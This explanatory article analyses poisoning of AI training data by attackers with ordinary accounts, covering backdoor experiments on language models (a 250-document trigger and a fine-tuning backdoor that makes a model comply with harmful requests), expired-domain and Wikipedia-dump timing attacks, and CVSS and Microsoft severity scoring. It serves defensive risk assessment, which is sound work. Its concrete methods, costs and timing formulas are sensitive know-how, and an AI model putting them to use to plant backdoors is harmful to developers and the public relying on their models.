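# Poisoning AI training data from an ordinary account: how an attacker's privileges shape the risk

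## Who the authenticated external attacker is and where training data can be changed

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, changes or relabels training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The damage may be general, as when a spam filter stops working, or it may be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Developers of large models now take training data from the public web, hired annotators and their own users, which gives many people outside the company some way to contribute.

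Suppose three people want to corrupt the same chatbot. A stranger learns that one of its training sets is a list of web addresses, buys a domain on that list and puts new pages there. A registered user rates the chatbot's answers, knowing that the company trains on the ratings. An employee edits a dataset directly. All three change what the model learns, but they have different access to the company's systems. The stranger never logs in to anything the company runs. Buying a domain requires an account with a registrar, but nobody checks that account when a crawler collects the page. The user logs in as a customer, and the employee logs in as staff.

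The user who rates answers is an authenticated external attacker, someone outside the organisation who acts through a login the system accepts. The domain buyer is an unauthenticated outsider, who can act only through what is open to everyone. The employee is an insider, someone who misuses access the organisation gave them for their work. Interns and contractors can also be insiders.

The labels "insider" and "external attacker" describe the person, but the system can check only the login. A thief who signs in with an employee's password is an external attacker, although the access log shows an employee. Contractors hired to write training examples are insiders, while a volunteer who signed up through an open web form is an outsider, even if both work in the same annotation tool.

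A request to use the data must pass two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, usually by a password, a token or a device certificate. Authorisation establishes what that account may do, such as read a dataset, rate an answer or overwrite a file. Each such permission is a privilege. Either check can fail on its own. An attacker with a stolen token defeats authentication, and authorisation then gives the attacker the permissions of the token's owner, as it was designed to. An account with more permissions than its owner needs is an authorisation mistake. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of application engineers who may need to work with real training data but do not need to change it.

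The dishonest rater passes both checks. The company invited strangers to open accounts and rate answers, and the attacker did so. Authentication shows only that the same account has come back, not that the person behind it is honest or that a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people.

### How an outsider comes to hold a login

The easiest way for an outside attacker to get authenticated access is to register. Where anyone can open an account, the attacker gets an ordinary user's permissions and can usually open many accounts, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. Each account can do very little, so the attacker relies on having many. OWASP describes a commercial example in which someone creates fake accounts and posts positive reviews of a product, the shop's recommendation model trains on those reviews, and the product rises in the recommendations.

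Legitimate enrolment requires somebody to let the participant in, perhaps after checking eligibility. A hospital might join a shared research project, a phone might join a training scheme run by its manufacturer, or a student might get a low-level seat on a university's machine-learning platform. The attacker either enrolled with bad intentions or later took over an honest participant's device. Enrolment often brings a permission that ordinary users lack. In federated learning, for example, many devices train on their own data and a central server merges the results, so an enrolled device sends changes to the model itself.

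Theft has the widest range of outcomes, because a stolen login gives the attacker whatever privileges its owner had. An attacker may get a password by phishing, or find an access token (a secret string that lets a program act as a given user) in published code. A hijacked account can also help the attacker steal others. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that phishing messages sent from such an account, and written by AI in the owner's usual style, pass the technical checks on the sender and lack the oddities that used to alert recipients. The paper makes this point about phishing in general, but it is reasonable to infer that the same method would work on people who maintain datasets.

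### Where the pipeline can be changed

A training pipeline is the steps that turn raw material into a stored model. A write path is any route by which an action taken under a login changes training data, labels, updates, code or stored models. Every stage of the pipeline has at least one. The third column below gives the login that would normally have the permission, inferred from how organisations tend to assign access. A badly configured platform may give the same permission to an account with far fewer privileges.

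| Stage | Write path | Login that normally allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Editing a page, posting text, uploading a file or dataset | None, or a self-registered account |
| Labelling | Assigning or correcting a label | Annotator account |
| Feedback | Rating or comparing a model's answers | Ordinary user account |
| Storage | Overwriting files in a database or cloud store | Staff account or a program's credentials |
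| Preprocessing | Changing the scripts that filter and format data | Developer account |
| Training | Sending a model update; altering code or settings | Enrolled device; engineer's account |
| Model registry | Uploading or replacing a finished model | Publisher's account or token |

Collection is the most exposed stage because it involves so much data. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, more than any staff could read. The developer gathers this text from many sources, and anyone who can write to one of them has a small way to influence the model.

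At the labelling stage, an attacker may control an example but not its label. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus engines decide whether to label it malicious. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. It typically takes more poisoned examples than when the attacker also controls the labels, but NIST considers the restriction a more realistic assumption. In at least one reported real-world case, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal came to misclassify that family.

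Feedback includes ratings, as well as conversations or reports that a developer reuses for training. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its exchanges on Twitter, and in 2016 users poisoned it and the company took it offline less than 24 hours after its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. NIST groups both incidents with VirusTotal because in each case the operator kept updating the model on new input. Users needed a Twitter account to talk to Tay on Twitter, but anyone can send mail to a Gmail address without a Google account.

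Fewer people can change the data at later stages of the pipeline, but their access is more useful to an attacker. OWASP lists breaking into the database and interfering with a transfer as two ways to alter data after collection. An attacker whose account already has write permission doesn't need to break in. Preprocessing scripts and the libraries they call are less obvious targets. They run inside the development environment with access to training data and model parameters, and someone who can change a filter can decide which examples are excluded from training.

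During training, an attacker can also work through an enrolled device's update or an engineer's code. NIST describes another attack that manipulates the random numbers used in one common training technique to make the model worse at chosen categories. Other teams and companies download finished models from the model registry, so an attacker who can replace a file there does not need to influence training.

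That last case is artifact tampering, which means altering a stored model or pipeline file directly, without going through training. Editing a preprocessing script also counts, even though the result is altered data. NIST and OWASP both make a similar distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning. A malicious update from a federated device is harder to classify, because the attacker forges part of the model but the server still combines it with other devices' updates. NIST classifies it as model poisoning.

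An attacker who poisons data can't be sure it will work, because the examples have to get past filters, the training run has to pick up the pattern, and later training must not erase it. An attacker who swaps a model file knows at once what the new file does, but tampering is in principle easier to detect. A defender can record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and check the file against it before use. The same check catches a web page that changed after a dataset's publisher listed it, but not a bad rating or a false article that was already there when the publisher recorded the hash.

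### How much access is enough

Researchers long described how much data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data, called the poisoning ratio. This was reassuring for large language models because developers train bigger models on more text. To reach a fixed share, an attacker would need more and more poisoned documents, and could hardly supply them from an ordinary account.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to about 260 billion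 tokens for the largest size. The team also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, which read as gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity (a score for how unpredictable a text is) of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

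The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier pretraining experiments had let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 poisoned documents of the same average length.

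The reason the number stays flat is not settled. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. In a side experiment, they taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, and again the count of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. They also tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that makes a raw model into an assistant. There, they taught the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

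A person with an ordinary account could feasibly write 250 documents, at least where the platform does not cap what one account can contribute. But the behaviour in the main runs was narrow. The model produced gibberish when it saw a trigger, which is more a nuisance than a serious threat. The paper leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models later go through, and in the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the results to bigger models is extrapolation.

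The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, a limitation that matters more for the question of logins. An actual attacker has to get them collected and past the filters, and would presumably have to write more than 250 for 250 to get through. The experiment measured how few poisoned documents are enough once they are in the training data, but did not test whether an attacker could get them there.

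The best-known evidence on that side is a survey that is becoming dated. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of the respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said third parties could. The researchers compared these answers with a review of poisoning research, most of it on image recognition. In 13 of the review's 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues concluded that poisoning research had assumed too powerful an attacker.

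They were surely right about the share of data, and the 250-document result has not made the objection entirely moot. Many of the older papers aimed to make a model worse at everything, and an attacker who wants general damage may well need a large share. A backdoor needs much less because it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, but the attacker must also be able to present the trigger to the finished model. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the respondents whose systems let outsiders both reach the training data and submit inputs, the figure fell from 6.6% to 4.7%. An attacker with a customer account on a chatbot that learns from its users has both kinds of access from the first day.

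Restricting access to training data also doesn't guarantee that the data is clean. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from such sources. An outsider who cannot access such a company's database may still be able to edit the websites that supply it. Stored models are another way around these access restrictions, since 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models from third parties.

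The survey does not show how many organisations let some outsiders reach training data through an account, or what those accounts could change. Its questionnaire offered three answers about training data: accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible at all. An outsider with a valid login falls under the second answer, for which the published results give no separate figure. The 6.6% counts only organisations that gave the first answer. The answers are also self-reported, lean towards Europe and North America, and describe industry practice in 2023.

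### What NIST's list of attacker capabilities covers

The most widely used vocabulary for these attacks is the taxonomy that NIST revised in March 2025. It sorts attacks by, among other things, what the attacker can control. For predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts, there are six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training examples.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters, for instance by sending malicious updates in federated learning.
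- Testing data control: altering the inputs that the finished model receives.
- Label limit: a restriction more than a power, which records whether the attacker can also set the labels on poisoned examples.
- Source code control: modifying the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses.
- Query access: submitting inputs and seeing the model's outputs.

For generative AI, such as chatbots, NIST lists four attacker capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access carry over, and resource control is new. An attacker with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. This can make a chatbot misbehave without any training, so it is not poisoning in the strict sense.

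The lists separate attacks well by mechanism. They show, for example, why a backdoor usually takes two capabilities, one to plant it and one to trigger it. But neither list records how the attacker gained a capability, including what kind of account they used, what permissions it had and how they got it. NIST's scheme therefore groups the domain buyer, the dishonest rater and the employee described earlier under training data control, although the buyer needed no login, the rater needed a free account and the employee needed a job. The closest either list comes is NIST's mention of public fine-tuning services under model control. Customers log in to use these services and normally change only a private copy of the model.

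NIST left this out on purpose. Its taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity, where schemes such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grade a weakness partly by the access an attacker must already have. This division is reasonable for a reference work, but an attacker with an account may cross it by using an ordinary platform permission, or a flaw in how the platform grants permissions, to do something whose effect shows up only in the trained model.

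## How a vulnerability score treats the attacker's privileges

CVSS rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its Privileges Required (PR) metric records how much access an attacker must have before the attack. Fluid Attacks' *Data and model poisoning*, an entry in the security-testing company's catalogue of vulnerability types, applies CVSS to manipulated training data. The entry lists the threat as an "Authenticated attacker from the Internet" and gives a default score of 5.0 (Medium). This score covers a whole type of weakness, so a tester may have to change it for an instance found in a real system.

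### What the default rating means

Fluid Attacks writes the rating as a string of abbreviated pairs, each giving a metric and its value. For example, PR:L means that Privileges Required is Low. The table explains the pairs using the definitions and weights that FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes for version 3.1.

| Metric | Value | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 | The attacker can work remotely, including over the internet |
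| Attack Complexity (AC) | High | 0.44 | Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Low | 0.62 | The attacker needs an ordinary user's permissions |
| User Interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | No other person has to do anything |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | – | The damage stays within the part of the system that one access-control mechanism governs |
| Confidentiality (C) | Low | 0.22 | The attacker sees some restricted information |
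| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 | The attacker can change some data, but only a limited amount or without controlling the consequences |
| Availability (A) | Low | 0.22 | The service slows down or has interruptions |

"Authenticated" corresponds to Low privileges, and "from the Internet" to the Network vector. Low privileges normally let a user change only their own settings and files. The privileges value would be None if the attacker needed no access, and High if the attack required something like an administrator's control.

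Fluid Attacks doesn't explain why it rates attack complexity as High, but the rating fits poisoning because success depends on the developer's filters and training run.

### Working out the score

The version 3.1 formula has two parts. Exploitability measures how easy the attack is, and multiplies a constant by the first four weights:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

Impact measures the damage. The formula subtracts each of the three impact weights from 1, multiplies the results together and subtracts the product from 1:

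1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78) = 0.525

When the scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies this figure by 6.42, giving an impact of 3.37. The two parts add up to 4.99, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the base score is 5.0.

The table below uses the same formula to show how much each judgement affects the score. Each row starts from the default rating and changes only what is listed in the first column.

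| Change | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.62 | 3.37 | 5.0 |
| Privileges Required: None | 2.22 | 3.37 | 5.6 |
| Privileges Required: High | 0.71 | 3.37 | 4.1 |
| Attack Complexity: Low | 2.84 | 3.37 | 6.3 |
| Integrity: High | 1.62 | 4.70 | 6.4 |
| Privileges None and Integrity High | 2.22 | 4.70 | 7.0 |

The score rises by 0.6 if the attacker needs no login, and by 1.4 if the analyst rates the damage to integrity as High. Either change alone leaves the entry in the Medium band (4.0 to 6.9), but both together move it into the High band.

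Requiring a login changes the score so little here partly because the formula multiplies the exploitability weights. High complexity already lowers exploitability, so the privileges weight has less effect. If complexity were Low, changing the required privileges from None to Low would lower the score from 7.3 to 6.3.

The weights are also based on judgements of severity, not on measurements of how much a login requirement deters attackers. FIRST's working group assigned real vulnerabilities to severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The group accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended level. A difference of 0.6 is barely larger than that tolerance, so it is weak evidence of how much safer a login makes a training pipeline.

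### Judging the impact

Low integrity impact is reasonable for a few dishonest ratings, because the attacker has little control over how they affect the model, but it is harder to justify for a working backdoor. FIRST allows High even when an attacker can change only some files, if the change has a direct and serious consequence. A backdoor that makes a bank's fraud detector approve the attacker's own payments would presumably qualify.

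The Low value for confidentiality, by contrast, may be too high. FIRST tells analysts to count only what the attacker gains. In its example, an attacker who could already read data gains the ability to write it, so only integrity is affected. Poisoning is usually similar, since it adds data without extracting any. With confidentiality set to None, the default score falls from 5.0 to 4.2. Fluid Attacks lists "embedding of malicious instructions" among the possible effects, and a model with such instructions might leak information later. But FIRST asks analysts to rate the outcome most directly and predictably associated with the attack, and a later leak would be an indirect result.

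Analysts disagree about these values even for ordinary software flaws. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/03/2025* (2025) compares scores from VulDB, a vulnerability database, with those of analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For one flaw, CVE-2025-1186, VulDB set Privileges Required to Low, while the NVD analyst chose None after finding no privilege that an attacker would need. The two agreed on only four of the eight metrics. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 10/11/2025* (2025) shows closer agreement on another flaw, CVE-2024-2134. The scores matched on seven metrics, but the NVD analyst raised the integrity impact from Low to High because the description listed no limiting factors. Assessors have also disagreed over how to score a flaw in ClearML, a shared machine-learning platform.

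### Why version 4.0 gives 1.3

Fluid Attacks also scores the entry under CVSS 4.0, as 1.3 (Low). The 5.0 and the 1.3 measure different things, so the lower score doesn't mean that poisoning became less dangerous between versions.

The 5.0 is a base score, which leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the weakness. The 1.3 includes a threat metric, Exploit Maturity, which Fluid Attacks sets to Proof-of-Concept. The closest figure in version 3.1 is the temporal score, which multiplies the base score by weights for the state of exploit code (0.94), the availability of a fix (0.95) and confidence in the report (1). The result is 4.47, rounded up to 4.5. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) introduced the labels CVSS-B, for a base score alone, and CVSS-BT, for one that includes the threat metric, to prevent this kind of confusion.

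The Proof-of-Concept value is doubtful. In version 4.0, it means that exploit code is public but the analyst knows of no attempt to use the weakness. This conflicts with the record for poisoning in general, because NIST lists real incidents such as the manipulation of Tay and of Gmail's spam filter. The next value up, Attacked, requires only a report of an attempted or successful attack, and would raise the score. The metric makes more sense for one flaw in one product, where an analyst can check whether anyone has exploited it.

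Even without the threat metric, scores from the two versions would not be directly comparable, because 4.0 does not use a formula of multiplied weights. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare them. A lookup table gives each set a score, and a calculation adjusts that score for where a particular combination falls within its set. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, scored a Node.js vulnerability under both versions in *CVSS V4.0* and found a difference of almost two points.

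Version 4.0 also narrowed Attack Complexity to defences that the attacker must get around, such as memory protections. Conditions that arise from how a system normally runs belong to a new metric, Attack Requirements. A filter for suspicious training examples would fit under complexity, but the chance that training doesn't pick up the attacker's pattern fits better under requirements. Fluid Attacks keeps the High complexity rating from version 3.1 and sets Attack Requirements to None.

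Version 4.0 also treats privileges differently. For an attack over the network that needs no help from another user, changing the required privileges from None to Low moves the vulnerability into a different set with its own score in the table, while changing them from Low to High keeps it in the same set and changes only the adjustment. The method therefore treats specially the boundary between no login and an ordinary login, which free accounts make hard to draw.

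### Whether a free account counts as a privilege

The version 3.1 definition of Privileges Required doesn't mention accounts that anyone can open. FIRST added two sentences about them in version 4.0. Under the first, how an attacker gets credentials before the attack ("e.g., free trial accounts") is outside the scope of the metric. The second covers self-service provisioned accounts, which people set up for themselves. These generally don't count as required privileges, provided that "the attacker can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack".

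The first sentence is fairly simple to apply. An analyst should look at what a login allows and ignore whether its holder bought it, stole it or got it with a free trial. A stolen annotator's password would count as Low and a stolen administrator's token as High, if the attack needs those permissions. Taken alone, the first sentence suggests that any attack that needs an ordinary account counts as Low, even when the account is free.

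The second sentence makes an exception, but its condition can be read in two ways. Suppose a chatbot company lets anyone register and rate answers immediately. An analyst could say that the attacker obtained the right to rate by filling in a form, so the attack needs no privileges beyond what any stranger can get and the value is None. A stricter analyst could reply that the attacker chose to register, but the company's software assigned the permissions. Because the attacker didn't grant themselves any privilege beyond those that came with the account, the value would stay Low.

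The timing is also unclear. The first sentence concerns credentials that the attacker gets before the attack, and the second concerns privileges gained during it, but registering could belong to either stage. The definition of None doesn't settle this, because in version 4.0 it describes an attacker who is "unauthenticated prior to attack". That fits someone who registers as the first step of the attack but not someone who registered a month earlier, although both needed the same free account.

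The two sentences are a recent addition. *Privileges Required*, from the US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, includes them in its current definition but not in its previous version. It also defines None slightly differently, as an attacker who is "unauthorized" before the attack, which does not help a company that authorises everyone who signs up.

The exception seems meant to stop a sign-up form from lowering a score when it keeps nobody out, and the looser reading serves that purpose better. Under that reading, a site where anyone can register and immediately start rating would count as None, as would a dataset platform where any new user can upload. If a moderator must approve each account, or the account must build up a history before its ratings count, the attacker can't grant themselves the permission and the value should be Low. An account that a university issues to its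 students would also be Low. This is an interpretation, and FIRST's word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

In version 3.1, the choice between these readings changes the poisoning entry's score by 0.6 points. Choosing None gives a registered rater the same value as an attacker with no account, even though the company can ban the rater's account or remove its ratings.

### Microsoft's alternative: who uses the model

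Microsoft sorts reports of flaws in its AI systems using its own severity table, which defines poisoning as tampering with a model's architecture, training code, hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) or training data. The severity depends on how the affected model is used. Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content shown directly to them, and Low if only the attacker is affected.

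The table doesn't include the attacker's login. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, which might include whether an attack needs an account, but it doesn't explain how much this counts. Poisoning a private model that nobody else uses would be classed as Low, while poisoning a shared chatbot through its user ratings would be classed as Critical, even if the attackers were customers with the same kind of account.

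The two schemes can therefore rate the same attack very differently. A poisoned chatbot that serves the public is Critical under Microsoft's table but Medium under the default CVSS rating. Even the highest impact values can't raise its CVSS rating to Critical. Under CVSS 3.1, a network attack of high complexity that needs Low privileges scores 7.5 if it causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the damage also crosses into a system under separate access control, the maximum is 8.5, still below the Critical threshold of 9.0. Microsoft uses its own scale, so the labels aren't equivalent, but the order of priorities clearly differs.

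Microsoft's question is probably more useful for deciding what to fix first. It separates a prank on a private copy from damage to thousands of users, while the CVSS default treats them alike. But Microsoft's question has only two outcomes. A backdoor that changes one product recommendation and one that hides a tumour on a medical scan are both Critical in the table because both affect other users.

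Microsoft also requires a report to show that the poisoning caused an effect in the final model, according to *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that announced the table. For a backdoor, the report must show that it persists into the final model and that specific inputs can trigger it. Showing only that an ordinary account could add 250 documents to a training set would not be enough. The post describes poisoning that affects only the attacker as out of scope, while the table rates it Low. The post refers readers to the table for the binding definitions. Both documents treat a direct change to a finished model's weights as ordinary tampering, which Microsoft rates under its older rules.

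### When there is no software flaw to score

A more basic objection to scoring poisoning at all is that CVSS describes software vulnerabilities, and poisoning may not require one. A dishonest rater may use the rating form exactly as its designers intended, and no software patch can make the form accept only sincere opinions.

How well CVSS fits a poisoning attack depends on the case, as two examples from earlier Microsoft guidance on triaging AI flaws show (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). In the first, an attacker submits legitimate antivirus software as malware, so that a classifier learns to treat it as malicious. The submission channel works as designed. In the second, a company trains a model on market data from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into that website through SQL injection, a flaw that lets typed input run as database commands. CVSS suits the injection flaw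 well, but that flaw is in the data provider's website, and the company that trains the model may have no vulnerable software of its own.

The rules for rating impact strengthen the objection. In its version 3.1 user guide, FIRST tells analysts to compare the attacker's privileges before and after exploitation. A rater who submits a thousand false ratings gains no privileges, and neither does a thief with an administrator's token, who may have been able to overwrite the dataset from the start. But FIRST also counts any "other negative outcome", and a corrupted model is surely one. So the impact rules don't exclude poisoning, although they fit it less neatly than an attack that gives a read-only user administrator privileges.

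The flaw could also lie in the pipeline as a whole, which accepts ratings from strangers without checking them. A tester can reasonably report that as a design weakness, but the analyst must then decide where the vulnerable system ends. If the rating service and the model have separate access controls, the scope may change from Unchanged to Changed, which raises the default score from 5.0 to 6.0. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, so a rating store that feeds a single model might not count as separate.

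A defender of the score can answer that organisations should not use it unchanged. Fluid Attacks says that its default may change with context, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges organisations to adjust published scores to their own systems. For example, an attack may need only an ordinary user's rights to run PowerShell, a Windows command tool. An organisation that restricts PowerShell to administrators can raise the required privileges for that attack from Low to High. A company that trained its AI only on ratings from a few trusted moderators could make a similar change.

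The same method can raise a score. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic model and judges that a poisoned version would do serious harm. Under version 3.1, the hospital can set both the integrity impact and the integrity requirement for that system to High. If it leaves out the temporal metrics and keeps everything else at the default, the score becomes 7.5.

This is a good answer for a hospital that knows how it uses its model. It works less well for someone who reads the 5.0 in a catalogue. FIRST intends a base score to describe a reasonable worst case, which users mostly adjust downwards, but the poisoning entry rates every impact Low, so users with an important model have to adjust it upwards. A busy team may never get to a Medium finding. Users also can't get an adjusted score from NVD, which publishes base scores for almost all known vulnerabilities but not scores customised to an organisation.

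Adjustment also can't add something that CVSS doesn't measure. Privileges Required rates the permissions an attacker needs, and no metric that affects the score counts how many accounts must have them. The value is the same whether the attacker can submit enough poisoned ratings from one free account or needs a thousand. Version 4.0 explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts from Attack Complexity. Its optional metric for attacks that can be automated concerns attacks on many targets and doesn't change the score. A company that caps how much each account can contribute may make poisoning much harder without changing the privileges value.

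## Wikipedia: what an account adds when anyone can edit

Many developers train language models on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia lets people edit most of its pages without registering, so an attacker planting text there may gain little from having an account. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one attack that needs no login with the dataset's publisher or its users, and another that works through Wikipedia edits. The paper's measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and Wikipedia has since changed both its accounts and the snapshots that developers train on.

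### Buying a domain that a dataset still lists

Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone training on it downloads the images from the original sites. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. But if a site's domain registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the content the publisher saw differs from what people download later.

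In 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten such datasets. Expired domains held 0.71% of LAION-400M's images. At July 2023 prices, a buyer who started with the domains that offered the most images per dollar could control at least 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

The buyer can't change the captions and reaches only people who download the images after the purchase. To see whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, and they found no sign in the two datasets they searched that anyone had carried out the attack.

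The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they chose a picture and a wrong label, such as "apple", then used the picture to replace the images for 1,000 captions that already contained that word. An image-recognition model trained on the altered data gave the wrong label for six of ten targets, although each target used only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat ten harmless pictures as explicit and succeeded with nine. These attacks needed domains hosting images with particular captions, for which the researchers budgeted $1,000. The $60 figure is the price of any 0.01% of the images, whatever their captions.

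### Editing an article just before a snapshot

A Wikipedia editor has much less control than a domain owner, because other editors can undo a malicious change within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site, so developers train on periodic snapshots, called dumps. If an attacker changes an article just before the dump reaches it, the dump keeps the change even if an editor soon reverts the article. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

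The attacker has to know when the dump will reach each article. In 2022, Wikipedia started a dump of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress live. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. The programs worked at a similar speed each time, which gives a simple prediction for any article:

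predicted time = start of this dump + (article's time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

Wikipedia did not publish when each article was copied for the last dump, but the researchers could estimate this from edit histories. Suppose a dump includes an edit made to one article at 09:10 but misses an edit made to the next article in line at 09:50. The program must have copied both articles between those times. The researchers fitted a straight line through many such clues and estimated past copying times to within 27 minutes on average. Their predictions for the next dump were mostly within 30 minutes of the estimates they made afterwards. They added the two errors and concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour.

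They then measured how long a malicious edit might last. They collected edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words such as "revert". They assumed that each matching edit undid the one immediately before it, and took the time between the two edits as the reversion time. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

This sample is only a rough guide to how an attack would go. It leaves out edits that nobody reverted, so it may understate how long a subtle change would survive. It also includes ordinary disagreements between editors, which may last longer than obvious vandalism. The researchers made no test edits because they thought doing so would be unethical.

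Finally, they combined the timing and reversion estimates. An edit fails if the attacker makes it after the dump has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it before the copy. The researchers knew only a range of times when each article could have been copied, so they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time and survived until the latest. They tried different safety margins, and with the best one, 6.5% of edits met this test. The figure is much lower than 32% mainly because the test is so strict.

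Carlini and colleagues describe their result as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but that would require editing every article, which they say limits on editing speed and IP address bans would probably prevent. They chose the safety margin using the same data they tested it on, which favours the attacker, but they allowed only one attempt per article, which has the opposite effect.

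For a smaller attack, 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that one timed edit gets into the dump. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dump, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to different articles, or one every 22 seconds during a dump that lasts a day. The attacker could manage with fewer by choosing quiet articles or repeating edits that someone removes. The edits would also have to get through the developer's filters, which the 6.5% does not cover.

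Wikipedia editions in other languages may be easier targets. The team repeated the estimate for 35 of them and found 22 more vulnerable than the English edition, mostly because dumps of small editions are shorter and easier to predict. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

### What each access level permits

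None of these calculations depends on the attacker having an account. The table shows what an attacker could gain by registering on English Wikipedia. The thresholds come from Wikipedia's page *Why create an account?* and its rough guide to extended confirmed protection.

| Level | How an editor gets it | What the editor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary account | Editing without logging in | Most pages, but not protected ones |
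| New registered account | Choosing a username | The same pages |
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | Also semi-protected pages; can create articles, rename pages and upload files |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits, or a grant from an administrator | Also pages under extended confirmed protection |
| Administrator | A successful request to the community | Also fully protected pages; can protect or delete pages and block editors |

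Wikipedia used to show the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) of anyone who edited without logging in. English Wikipedia stopped doing this on 4 November 2025 and now lists such edits under a temporary account with a name like "~2025-01234-78", according to *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper. The site recognises the editor by a browser cookie that expires after three months (Wikipedia's request for comment on the temporary account IP-viewer right, 2025). The name also differs between browsers and devices. A temporary account is closer to having no login than to having a registered account, because the cookie shows only that the same browser has come back.

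Registering does not immediately let an attacker edit more pages, since new accounts cannot edit semi-protected pages either. Its main benefit is that the attacker can start working towards autoconfirmed status. Under the looser reading of CVSS 4.0's rule on self-service accounts, a new account would not count as a privilege, but autoconfirmed status would, because the attacker has to earn it.

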